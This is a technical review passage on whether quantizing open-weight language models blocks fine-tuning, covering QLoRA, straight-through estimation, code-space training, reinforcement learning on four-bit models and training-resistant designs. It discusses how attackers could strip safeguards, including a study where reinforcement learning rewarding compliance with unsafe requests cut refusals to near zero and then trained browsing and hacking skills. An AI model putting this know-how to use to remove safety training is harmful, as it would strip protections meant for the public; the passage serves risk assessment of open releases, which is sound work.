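Experiments since 2023 show that quantization doesn't block training. Attackers can train adapters beside the rounded weights, and newer methods can train the rounded weights themselves. This works even though quantization, unlike scaling layers or inserting matrices, can't be undone to recover the exact original weights.

### Training beside a rounded matrix

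Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *OneComp*, give the standard formulas for evenly spaced levels. To store a weight w in b bits, the developer picks a scale s, which is the gap between neighbouring levels, and a whole number z that lines the levels up with zero. The stored code is

q = round(w/s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1,

and dequantization turns it back into an ordinary number:

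ŵ = s × (q − z).

If w lies within the range of the levels, the error is at most s/2.

For example, suppose a block of four weights forms a matrix W with rows (0.9, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.1), and each weight is stored in two bits, which allows the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights span 1.5, so s is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and z is 1. The available levels are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The four weights get the codes 3, 0, 2 and 1, and the dequantized matrix Ŵ has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0).

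Now add a LoRA adapter of rank one, with a row A of two numbers and a column B of two numbers. The layer computes

y = Ŵx + B(Ax).

Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to y. The backward pass then needs three derivatives (ᵀ swaps rows and columns):

- for B: g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: Bᵀgxᵀ
- for the input x, to pass on to earlier layers: (Ŵ + BA)ᵀg

Ŵ appears only in the last of these, as a constant. It needs no derivative of its own because nothing will update it. The developer rounded the weights before release, so the backward pass never goes through a rounding operation.

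LoRA usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. Let A be (0.3, 0.4), the input be (2, 1), and the correct output be (2.5, 0). The quantized layer gives (1.5, 1), so the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2 and g is (−2, 2). Since Ax is 1, the derivative for B is also (−2, 2). The derivative for A is zero because B is still zero. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes (0.2, −0.2). The output moves to (1.7, 0.8) and the loss falls to 1.28, while the four stored codes stay the same.

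The layer also passes (−1, 1) back to earlier layers. Without rounding, it would have passed back (−1, 1.4), but (−1, 1) is the exact derivative for the quantized model, which is the one the attacker is training.

### QLoRA

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) made this practical for large models. They wrote that existing techniques for shrinking models by quantization worked for inference but broke down during training. QLoRA dequantizes each four-bit matrix to 16 bits whenever the forward or backward pass uses it, and keeps the adapters in 16 bits throughout.

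Three techniques reduced the memory needed. The first is a number format called NF4. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so formats with evenly spaced levels use too many of them on rare large values. NF4 spaces its sixteen levels so that each covers about the same share of a bell curve. Across models from four families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, average perplexity on web text (lower is better) was 27.41 with NF4 and 34.34 with evenly spaced levels.

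QLoRA keeps one scaling factor for every 64 weights, which adds half a bit per weight if each factor is stored in 32 bits. Double quantization cuts this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the scaling factors to eight bits, saving about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion parameters. Paged optimizers handle brief peaks in memory use by moving optimizer state to the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out, then moving it back for the update.

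Together these reduced the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. Training took 24 hours. A 33-billion-parameter model trained in under 12 hours on a consumer GPU with 24 GB.

Dettmers and colleagues then checked whether the four-bit base made training less effective. They trained adapters on 16-bit and four-bit versions of LLaMA and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are the scores after training on FLAN v2, a large collection of instructions and answers:

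| LLaMA size | No fine-tuning | Adapters on a 16-bit base | Adapters on an NF4 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.1% | 45.6% | 44.5% |
| 13 billion | 46.9% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| 33 billion | 57.8% | 60.5% | 59.2% |
| 65 billion | 63.4% | 62.5% | 63.9% |

The average score across the four sizes and two training datasets was 53.0% with the 16-bit base and 53.1% with the NF4 base. The smallest model provides the best evidence, because training raised its score by about ten points on either base. Training hardly changed the score at 65 billion parameters, so a tie there is weak evidence of how well the model learned.

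The comparison with training all the weights in 16 bits covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters. On a test of following written instructions, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model scored 55.3 with QLoRA and 54.9 with full training. Matching full training required adapters on every linear layer of the network, whereas the common practice then was to put them on only two of the attention matrices.

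QLoRA also changed behaviour that MMLU does not measure. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA, which was built to continue text, on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers. Human raters compared the resulting chatbot, Guanaco 65B, with commercial systems on 80 prompts. On the Elo scale used in chess, Guanaco scored 1,023, compared with 916 for the ChatGPT of the time and 1,176 for GPT-4.

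### Two bits and below

At two bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fits in about 18 GB. In the worked example, using four bits instead of two would have put the levels 0.1 apart instead of 0.5 and cut the largest rounding error from 0.25 to 0.05. An adapter for a two-bit model therefore has to compensate for much larger rounding errors than one for a four-bit model, in addition to learning the new task.

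One way to help is to start the adapter from a nonzero value that cancels part of the rounding error. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how LoftQ does this by choosing the quantized matrix and the starting adapter together. In the example, the error W − Ŵ has rows (−0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and LoftQ would start the adapter from a low-rank approximation of this error.

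The starting point matters much more at two bits than at four. *LowRA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LoftQ with PiSSA, which decomposes the original matrix before quantizing. On Llama-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text at four bits was 5.26 with LoftQ and 5.53 with PiSSA. At two bits it was 8.63 with LoftQ and 1,920 with PiSSA, so the PiSSA model was useless.

LowRA gives different parts of each matrix one, two or four bits, depending on how much rounding damages them. Zhou and colleagues report that adapters still trained accurately on bases with an average of 1.15 bits per weight, and that memory use fell by as much as 50%. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a related method, ApiQ, performs about as well at three bits as 16-bit fine-tuning. Researchers are still improving the results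 at two bits. In *Preserve-Then-Quantize* (2026), a better starting adapter raised the two-bit LLaMA-2 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 1.4 percentage points.

Not all of these techniques would help someone who has only the published low-bit file. LoftQ and LowRA start from the original weights, which are needed to compute the error W − Ŵ. If a developer publishes only a two-bit model, an attacker has to start the adapter from zero, as in QLoRA, and learn any corrections for that error from data.

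Training an adapter on a quantized model can work for an easy task. In *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization*, Ye, Tang and Ngai (2025) trained RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Separate QLoRA adapters reached strong accuracy at each setting from 2.5 to 4 bits. A single adapter shared by all the settings was much less accurate, because each version of the model has its own rounding errors. So if a developer publishes a model at several bit widths, an attacker who wants good results on all of them may have to train an adapter for each.

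### Getting a gradient through rounding

Changing the stored codes is harder than training an adapter because rounding has no useful derivative. A small change to a weight usually leaves its code the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating rounding in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives a derivative of 1. The method keeps a precise copy of each weight, rounds it for the forward pass, and applies the update to the precise copy.

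Small updates to the hidden copies can add up until a code changes. If the two-bit matrix is trained without the adapter, the hidden copies start at the dequantized values, 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the same input and target, the derivatives for the four weights are −4, −2, 4 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the third copy falls by 0.04 per step. Its code stays the same for six steps, but on the seventh the copy reaches 0.22, which rounds to 0 instead of 0.5. The output becomes (1.5, 0), and the loss drops from 2 to 1. On the thirteenth step, the second copy reaches −0.24 and also rounds to 0, which changes the output to (2, 0) and lowers the loss to 0.25.

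*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who applied it to neurons that output only 0 or 1. The gradient estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but is not guaranteed to with more layers.

### Defences that relied on broken gradients

Computer security researchers have already tested defences that depend on the attacker having no usable gradient, in work on adversarial examples. These are inputs, often images, altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Several research groups therefore added steps to their classifiers that have no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values.

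*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

Their main technique runs the defence as normal in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Rounding pixel values or compressing an image as a JPEG changes the image only slightly, so for these defences they used the identity function, which amounts to the straight-through estimator. They attacked five image transformations, including these two. The strongest had kept the classifier's accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

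A defence called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with bits showing whether it exceeded each of a series of thresholds. Without further training against attacks, the classifier kept 50% accuracy against an attack that the defence's designers had devised. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the thresholds with ramps in the backward pass, accuracy fell to 0% for alterations of the same size.

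They also defeated PixelDefend, which cleans up an image through a computation so deep that gradients vanish during backpropagation. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy under attack, and an attack using a substitute gradient reduced it to 9%. The same approach could also work against a gradient-blocking barrier hidden inside a language model, because an attacker who can find the barrier and approximate it with a smooth function does not need its real gradient.

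The parallel with fine-tuning is imperfect, because these attackers changed inputs and a fine-tuner changes weights. Athalye and colleagues also argued that a defence gains nothing by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one, whereas under the locking factor, added effort counts as protection. But rounding offers little protection by either standard, because its smooth substitute is known in advance and takes almost no computation.

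### Changing the codes themselves

The straight-through estimator becomes noisy at one or two bits per weight. Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues (2024), in *PV-Tuning*, looked for a way to change codes without the estimator. They found that any learning rate high enough to change a code made training diverge.

PV-Tuning alternates between two kinds of update. It first adjusts the values that the codes stand for, using ordinary backpropagation. Then it selects the weights whose gradients indicate the largest changes and moves only those to new codes, so that each matrix changes by at most about 1% per step. When only a few weights can move, the curvature of the loss is lower, by at least a factor of ten in the paper's measurements, so the learning rate can be high enough to change codes without making training diverge.

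Malinovskii and colleagues tested several ways of training Llama 2 7B in three low-bit formats. Two use vector quantization, which stores a group of weights as a reference to an entry in a shared codebook. They measured average accuracy on five tests of common sense and basic science, on which the 16-bit model scored 64.8%.

| Training method | GPTQ, 2.14 bits | Vector quantization, 1.58 bits | AQLM, 2.01 bits |
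|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning of the whole model | 29.0% | 43.4% | 53.2% |
| Values trained, codes fixed | 46.3% | 52.1% | 56.6% |
| Straight-through estimator | 50.6% | 52.6% | 57.0% |
| PV-Tuning | 52.2% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Both combined | 51.9% | 55.2% | 58.2% |

With a better configuration, PV-Tuning brought a two-bit Llama 3 8B to 64.4%, against 68.6% for the 16-bit original. A two-bit Mistral 7B reached 66.3%, against 69.4%, and Phi-3 Mini reached 65.7%, against 70.5%. These runs trained the quantized models to imitate their originals, so they show that gradient-based training can adjust low-bit codes to recover lost accuracy, but not yet that it can teach the models something new.

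Changing the codes takes more hardware than QLoRA because it requires a gradient for every dequantized weight. A 7-billion-parameter model still fits on one GPU, but a 70-billion-parameter model took a server with eight A100s. The longest run, on eight GPUs, beat earlier methods after two days and stopped improving after eight days.

Later work has reduced the amount of data needed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LC-QAT*, replaced the codebook lookup, which blocks gradients, with a learned formula that lets them through. Their two-bit models outperformed those from earlier training methods, though they used between 0.1% and 10% as much training data.

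### Teaching new tasks in four-bit codes

In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) came closer to what an attacker would want to do. They taught four-bit models new tasks and required the result to be an ordinary four-bit model with no adapter.

The GradCodeS method uses the gradient to guide its search. Moving by one code can change a weight by a large or small amount, depending on the scale of its block and the gap between levels, so the method first corrects the gradient for those differences. It then computes a target point, samples several sets of valid codes near it, and runs the model with each set. It keeps the set with the lowest loss, or the current codes if none is better.

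They compared methods on GSM8K, using about 7,000 training examples and three small open-weight models:

| Model and training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, not trained | 37.5% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Four-bit, not trained | 27.1% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| 16-bit, trained with adapters | 39.7% | 38.9% | 67.1% |
| Four-bit, QLoRA with adapter kept | 39.6% | 38.2% | 65.1% |
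| Four-bit, PV-Tuning | 38.7% | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Four-bit, GradCodeS (better of two versions) | 45.7% | 41.6% | 67.1% |

Every four-bit method in the table recovered at least the performance lost to rounding, and GradCodeS beat 16-bit training on the two smaller models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the limited choice of codes keeps a model from overfitting a small dataset. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on a larger set of 167,000 examples, 16-bit training scored 55.9% and GradCodeS scored 54.5%.

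They also trained the models on MASSIVE, a dataset in which the model must turn requests to a voice assistant into structured commands, a task somewhat like calling a tool. Before training, the four-bit Llama-3.2-1B got none of the requests entirely right. It got 64.5% right after PV-Tuning and 69.2% after GradCodeS, compared with 63.1% for the 16-bit model after training. None of these models has more than about 3 billion parameters, so these experiments don't establish that the method works on large ones.

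### Adapters with one bit per number

QLoRA rounds the base model to four bits but keeps the adapter in 16 bits. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) reduces the adapter to one bit per number. Each entry of the adapter's matrices, A and B, is either +1 or −1, and one learned scale per layer sets the size of the correction. Training uses the straight-through estimator. Each entry has a hidden 32-bit copy, and the forward pass uses only the copy's sign.

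The experiments used adapters trained on four-bit models with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Each score is an average over six benchmarks. BQ-LoRA has two variants, and the table gives the better one's score for each model.

| Base model in NF4 | QLoRA | BQ-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.3 | 76.3 |
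| LLaMA-2 7B | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B (one run) | 59.2 | 58.1 |

During training, the method's hidden copies take as much memory as QLoRA's adapters, and each step takes up to 4% longer. But the finished adapter for Qwen2.5-72B shrinks from 128 megabytes to about 8, small enough to send by email. Anyone who already has the four-bit base model could then apply an adapter somebody else trained without doing any training themselves.

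Part of BQ-LoRA's lead on the Qwen models comes from changing them less. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.3 on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. QLoRA lowered the score to 43.3, while BQ-LoRA lowered it only to 52.7. BQ-LoRA also fitted the new examples less closely, with a final training loss of 1.18 against QLoRA's 1.02. Someone trying to change a model's behaviour might prefer QLoRA for its closer fit, even if it does more damage elsewhere.

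The IFEval result is also indirect evidence about how easily someone could remove safeguards from a four-bit model. Park and Lee trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and were not trying to make the model worse at following instructions, yet 3,000 steps of QLoRA training undid a good part of the instruction-following ability the developer had trained in. The evidence is only indirect because IFEval doesn't measure refusals of harmful requests.

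### What rounding costs the fine-tuner

The most common inconvenience is in merging the finished adapter into the base weights, which people often do with a 16-bit model so they can publish the result as a single ordinary model. With a four-bit base, the merged weights have to be rounded back to four bits, which can erase the effect of the training.

In the two-bit example, BA has rows (0.06, 0.08) and (−0.06, −0.08) after one step, so Ŵ + BA has rows (1.06, −0.42) and (0.44, −0.08). Rounding these to the levels −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives back the old matrix, so the loss returns to 2.

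Wu and colleagues measured the same effect in real models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.2% on GSM8K when its QLoRA adapter was kept separate. Merging the adapter into the weights and requantizing them lowered the score to 24.8%, slightly below that of the four-bit model before fine-tuning. The same steps lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 65.1% to 49.1%, the same as before fine-tuning. On MASSIVE, all three models again got no request entirely right after merging and requantizing.

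An attacker can avoid the problem by not merging the adapter into the base model. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) describes training in several stages. For the smaller, unquantized models, the researchers merged the adapter into the base before each new stage. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had to be in four bits to fit in GPU memory, they kept the adapter separate and trained it through every stage. In tests by Wu and colleagues, keeping the adapter separate raised the average storage from 4 to 4.08 bits per weight.

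An attacker can also dequantize the base model, add the adapter and save the result in 16 bits, which makes the file about four times as large. QA-LoRA restricts the adapter to a form that merges more easily into low-bit weights, but it learned less in the tests by Wu and colleagues, scoring 34.2% on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B. GradCodeS needs no merging because it trains the codes themselves.

The loss of precision also reduces the accuracy an attacker can reach. After training with adapters, the four-bit Llama-3.2-3B scored two points lower on GSM8K than the 16-bit version. An attacker who needs the last few points of accuracy therefore needs the original weights. But the four-bit model does not cost more to train. Someone with the original weights and only one GPU would probably quantize them anyway before using QLoRA, so a developer who publishes a four-bit model saves them that step. The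 locking factor is therefore close to 1 for any level of performance that the four-bit model can reach.

Coarser rounding further limits what a fine-tuner can achieve, but it limits honest users in the same way. Even after PV-Tuning, Llama 3 8B scored only 50.0% at about one bit per weight, compared with 68.6% in 16 bits. Llama 2 70B fell from 72.4% to 64.6% at 1.14 bits, about the same score as the 16-bit Llama 2 7B. A developer who compressed the larger model that far would lose about as much ability on these tests as by releasing a model one-tenth the size, and people could still train adapters on the compressed model.

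## Experiments: reinforcement learning and agent training on quantized models

Most fine-tuning experiments so far have trained models on examples. Developers usually also train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Rounding could cause more trouble here because it affects both the attempts and the training updates. However, four-bit models have learned about as well as 16-bit ones on mathematics problems. There is less evidence on long tasks that involve using tools.

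### One round of reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments below use GRPO or a close variant, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the final answer.
3. The optimizer raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for those in the worse ones.

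The advantage A sets the direction and strength of the push:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's reward and the other two figures describe the whole group. If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

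The model has to succeed sometimes before training begins. *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models (Verma, 2026), gives roughly 20% to 80% as the useful range of success rates. For an agent, one attempt is a whole session of reasoning, tool calls and results, so the first success can be hard to get.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Generating the model's attempts at a task takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so engineers usually run that step in a fast inference program and compute the gradients in a separate training program. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, and the difference grows when the inference program uses four-bit weights and the training program uses 16-bit weights.

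Suppose a model chooses between actions A and B, which both earn a reward of 1, so training should not change their probabilities. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.6, set by a single number θ through the logistic function. Raising θ changes the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.4 and that of B at a rate of −0.6. The simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies these rates by the raw reward. If actions are sampled with the trainer's own probabilities, the average update to θ is proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But if the sampler gives each action a probability of 0.5, the average becomes 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, and training makes A less likely even though both actions earn the same reward.

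The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, which is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. This brings the average push back to zero. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this ratio corrects only the choice of the next token, not the chance of reaching that point in the text. Small differences also compound over a long attempt. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 5,000-token attempt differ by a factor of about 150.

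Even when the trainer and the inference program use identical 16-bit weights, the mismatch between their probabilities can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared a standard inference program with one that reproduced the trainer's probabilities exactly. The validation reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the standard program, but reached 0.534 with the exact one. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi et al., 2025) found that switching to a 16-bit format with finer steps almost eliminated the mismatch.

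Someone who has only a four-bit release can load the same weights into both the sampling program and the training program, so the release itself doesn't create a gap in precision between them. That gap mainly affects people who have 16-bit weights and sample from a rounded copy to save time.

### QeRL

*QeRL* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and three universities, uses the same four-bit weights for sampling and training. The method freezes Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and trains rank-32 adapters beside them. It stores the frozen weights in NVFP4, a four-bit format in which each block of 16 values shares a scale. Unlike QLoRA's NF4, NVFP4 does not need a slow table lookup before each multiplication.

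The largest model fitted on a single H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, a training step ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as with adapters on a 16-bit base, while QLoRA was slower than the 16-bit setup. A four-bit base can thus reduce the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning.

These are average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems:

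| Model and training | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, not trained | 28.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| Four-bit, not trained | 25.7 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| 16-bit, adapters | 35.7 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Four-bit, adapters | 37.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| Four-bit, adapters and added noise | 36.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 37.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 |

Huang and colleagues argue that rounding can help reinforcement learning because the errors flatten the model's probabilities, so it tries a wider range of solutions and has more chances to find a good one. The errors stay fixed during training, so their method, QeRL, adds random noise and gradually reduces it. On the harder problems, the four-bit model's reward rose quickly within about 200 steps, while the 16-bit model with adapters took more than 500.

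The evidence that noise helps is mixed. The four-bit runs used twice the learning rate of the 16-bit adapter runs, which tended to collapse at higher rates. In a comparison at the lower rate, the four-bit model was only marginally better. The 32-billion-parameter model's lead over 16-bit adapters comes mostly from two small sets of contest problems, and on the 500-problem MATH test it scored 83.3 to the adapters' 83.6. Results also depend on the four-bit format. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% with NF4, 88.1% in 16 bits and 88.5% with NVFP4.

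Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, found a modest cost from using QLoRA. Their scores are average rewards on five mathematics tests, with 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format:

| Qwen3 model | Not trained | All weights trained, full precision | Four-bit QLoRA | Weights rounded to eight bits during training |
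|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.164 | 0.307 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.212 | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.325 |
| 4 billion | 0.451 | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.443 |
| 8 billion | 0.473 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 0.496 |

QLoRA achieved about half of the full-precision gain on the smallest model and nearly all of it on the 4-billion-parameter one. The last column used the straight-through estimator, which did worse than QLoRA on the three larger models despite its finer rounding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that sudden rounding disrupts reinforcement learning. The QLoRA runs also used a learning rate 100 times higher, so the columns differ in more than precision.

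Verma found no significant difference between NF4 and 16-bit bases for a 32-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. In an initial single run, the 16-bit model scored 6.7 points higher on AIME, a contest with 30 problems, but over four random seeds the NF4 model averaged 52.5% and the 16-bit model 50.0%. The model had scored 47.5% before training, and both gains were too small to distinguish from noise, so the similar AIME scores are weak evidence of how well either version learns.

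### How large an adapter has to be

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that learning something as broad as acting as an agent requires training all of a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt may yield only about one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded, while in supervised training every token of an example carries information about what to write.

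In its example, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, almost ten times the number of bits. In the experiments, even rank-1 adapters performed as well as training all the weights, provided each method used its best learning rate.

The argument should also apply to agents that receive a single reward for a long session. Rewarding separate tool calls, as *Klear-AgentForge* does, provides more information to learn, but a rank-32 adapter for the same Llama model has about 88 million parameters, which is enough to store it. The experiments covered only mathematics, where the model does not have to react to a changing environment.

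*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested adapters on tool use in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Supervised training with adapters gave the best results in 15 of 18 settings where the training and test data came from the same source. When the sources differed, GRPO gave the best results slightly more often, but its average lead over supervised training was under one point. Adapters also did better than training all the weights, which Laskar and colleagues attribute to adapters preserving more of the model's existing agentic behaviour. The study did not vary numerical precision.

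An attacker may not need reinforcement learning to teach a model to call tools. *CyberNeuro* (2026) describes a medical-imaging assistant made by fine-tuning a four-bit Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA on recorded tool use. The researchers trained about 81 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model. A second round of training improved the assistant's commands but made it act too readily, and in four diagnostic cases it became less likely to refrain from acting when evidence was missing.

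### Coding agents that practise in four bits

The largest agent-training experiments with four-bit numbers come from Alibaba. In *TRACE*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters on coding and other long tasks, in sessions of up to 256,000 tokens. During sampling, they stored most of the weights in four bits and rounded many of the activations and the model's working memory of earlier text. QeRL keeps activations in 16 bits, which avoids part of the difficulty this rounding causes.

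Rounding activations can turn tiny differences between the sampler and the trainer into large ones. In one example, the trainer computed an activation of 60.24 and the sampler computed 59.76. Dividing by a scale of 24 gives 2.51 and 2.49, which round to the nearest available levels, 3 and 2. Multiplying by the scale again gives 72 and 48, so a difference of 0.48 became a difference of 24.

The usual remedy is to imitate the sampler's rounding in the trainer's forward pass and compute the backward pass in 16 bits. This doesn't help when the sampler and trainer round in opposite directions. TRACE stores some information about how the sampler rounded and uses it to guide the trainer's rounding.

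| Model and test | 16-bit sampling | Four-bit, usual remedy | Four-bit, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion, DeepSWE (software engineering) | 33.4 | 28.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 68.8 | 60.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion, GDPval (professional work) | 90.3 | 88.7 | 90.2 |

Agents can therefore learn from long sessions they ran in four bits. But the backward pass still ran in 16 bits, and Alibaba's engineers could start from their own higher-precision weights. Someone with only a four-bit file could dequantize it and train the 16-bit copy, but would start from rounded values. The TRACE experiments do not measure how much this rounding would hurt training.

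### Training gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in four bits, so outsiders who train it have to start from rounded weights. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes converting the weights to 16 bits, which makes the training updates more stable, then fine-tuning the model and training it again to work in four bits. This raised the 20-billion-parameter version's pass rate from 30% to 98% on a test of whether it avoids refusing harmless requests.

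Reinforcement learning also works with the weights loaded in four bits. Unsloth's *gpt-oss Reinforcement Learning*, a guide from a company that makes training software, says the smaller gpt-oss model needs 15 GB of memory, which is available on a free cloud GPU. In Unsloth's *Tutorial*, the model learns to write programs that play the puzzle game 2048, and earns rewards for code that runs and wins. Because the program plays the game, the task is less demanding for the model than acting over many turns.

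Software can hinder training even when the weights do not. Unsloth warns against training gpt-oss with Flash Attention 3, a fast routine for computing attention. The routine has no backward pass for a feature that the model uses, so it can run the model but not train it correctly. Users can choose another routine.

*Unlocking Agentic RL Training for GPT-OSS*, a January 2026 engineering retrospective by Zhu, Sang and colleagues, covers training in which the model plans, calls tools and adapts to the results. Because they worked outside OpenAI, they could start only from the published four-bit values or a 16-bit conversion of them. Their work is an example of agent training on a quantized release, but it can't show how much the rounding hurt performance, because OpenAI has not published an unrounded gpt-oss for comparison.

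For OpenAI's own study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) started with a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b rather than the released version, which had similar capabilities. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model with OpenAI's best internal methods. A first round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly 0%, while the model kept its general abilities.

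For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning. Its scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a terminal on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the harder simulated networks without hints. It often used its time poorly, misused tools or stopped too early.

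The study shows how easily reinforcement learning can remove refusals and how little further agent training helped with hacking. It does not establish that the published four-bit file trains equally well, since OpenAI used another checkpoint. It also does not show how hard it is to turn a pure question-answering model into an agent, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse and to carry out tasks with tools. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected targeted improvements, not a dramatic change.

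### Longer tasks and fewer bits

*BitRL* (2026) used the lowest precision of these reinforcement learning experiments, with a two-billion-parameter language model whose weights can take only three values. The researchers kept the model frozen and trained a small network of about 50,000 parameters to pick actions based on the model's internal state, along with a similar network to estimate how well the task was going. This method can build a simple controller with little compute, but the experiment does not show that such a model can learn to plan and write its own tool calls.

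Rounding can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four-bit and full-precision coding agents but did not train them. Some reached similar final accuracy but took different steps, used tools differently and failed in different ways. An ordinary benchmark may therefore miss damage that matters over a longer task.

None of these experiments trained a model with weights of two bits or fewer to use tools over long sessions. This could be much harder because errors compound over many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of its attempts. At 97% per step it finishes 22%, and at 90% about 0.5%. At 90%, a group of four attempts would almost always contain four failures, which would give GRPO no signal to learn from. An attacker could begin with recorded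 demonstrations, shorter tasks or rewards for single steps. These are already common ways of training agents, but how well they would work at two bits is untested.

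## Experiments: models rebuilt to resist training

A quantized model has the same structure as the original, so ordinary training methods need little change to work on it. Some researchers have instead changed the structure, or the way pre-training shapes the weights. TaylorMLP replaces weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, but an attacker can reverse this in minutes. Private Mask Pre-Training keeps secret which weights the developer trained, but fine-tuning can still improve the model substantially. DLR-Lock replaces each wide layer with a deep chain of thin ones, and has the best evidence that it increases the resources needed for training.

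### TaylorMLP: a series in place of the weights

Each transformer block contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) designed TaylorMLP to hide the second matrix. Users could then test a model on private data before asking the developer for the ordinary weights.

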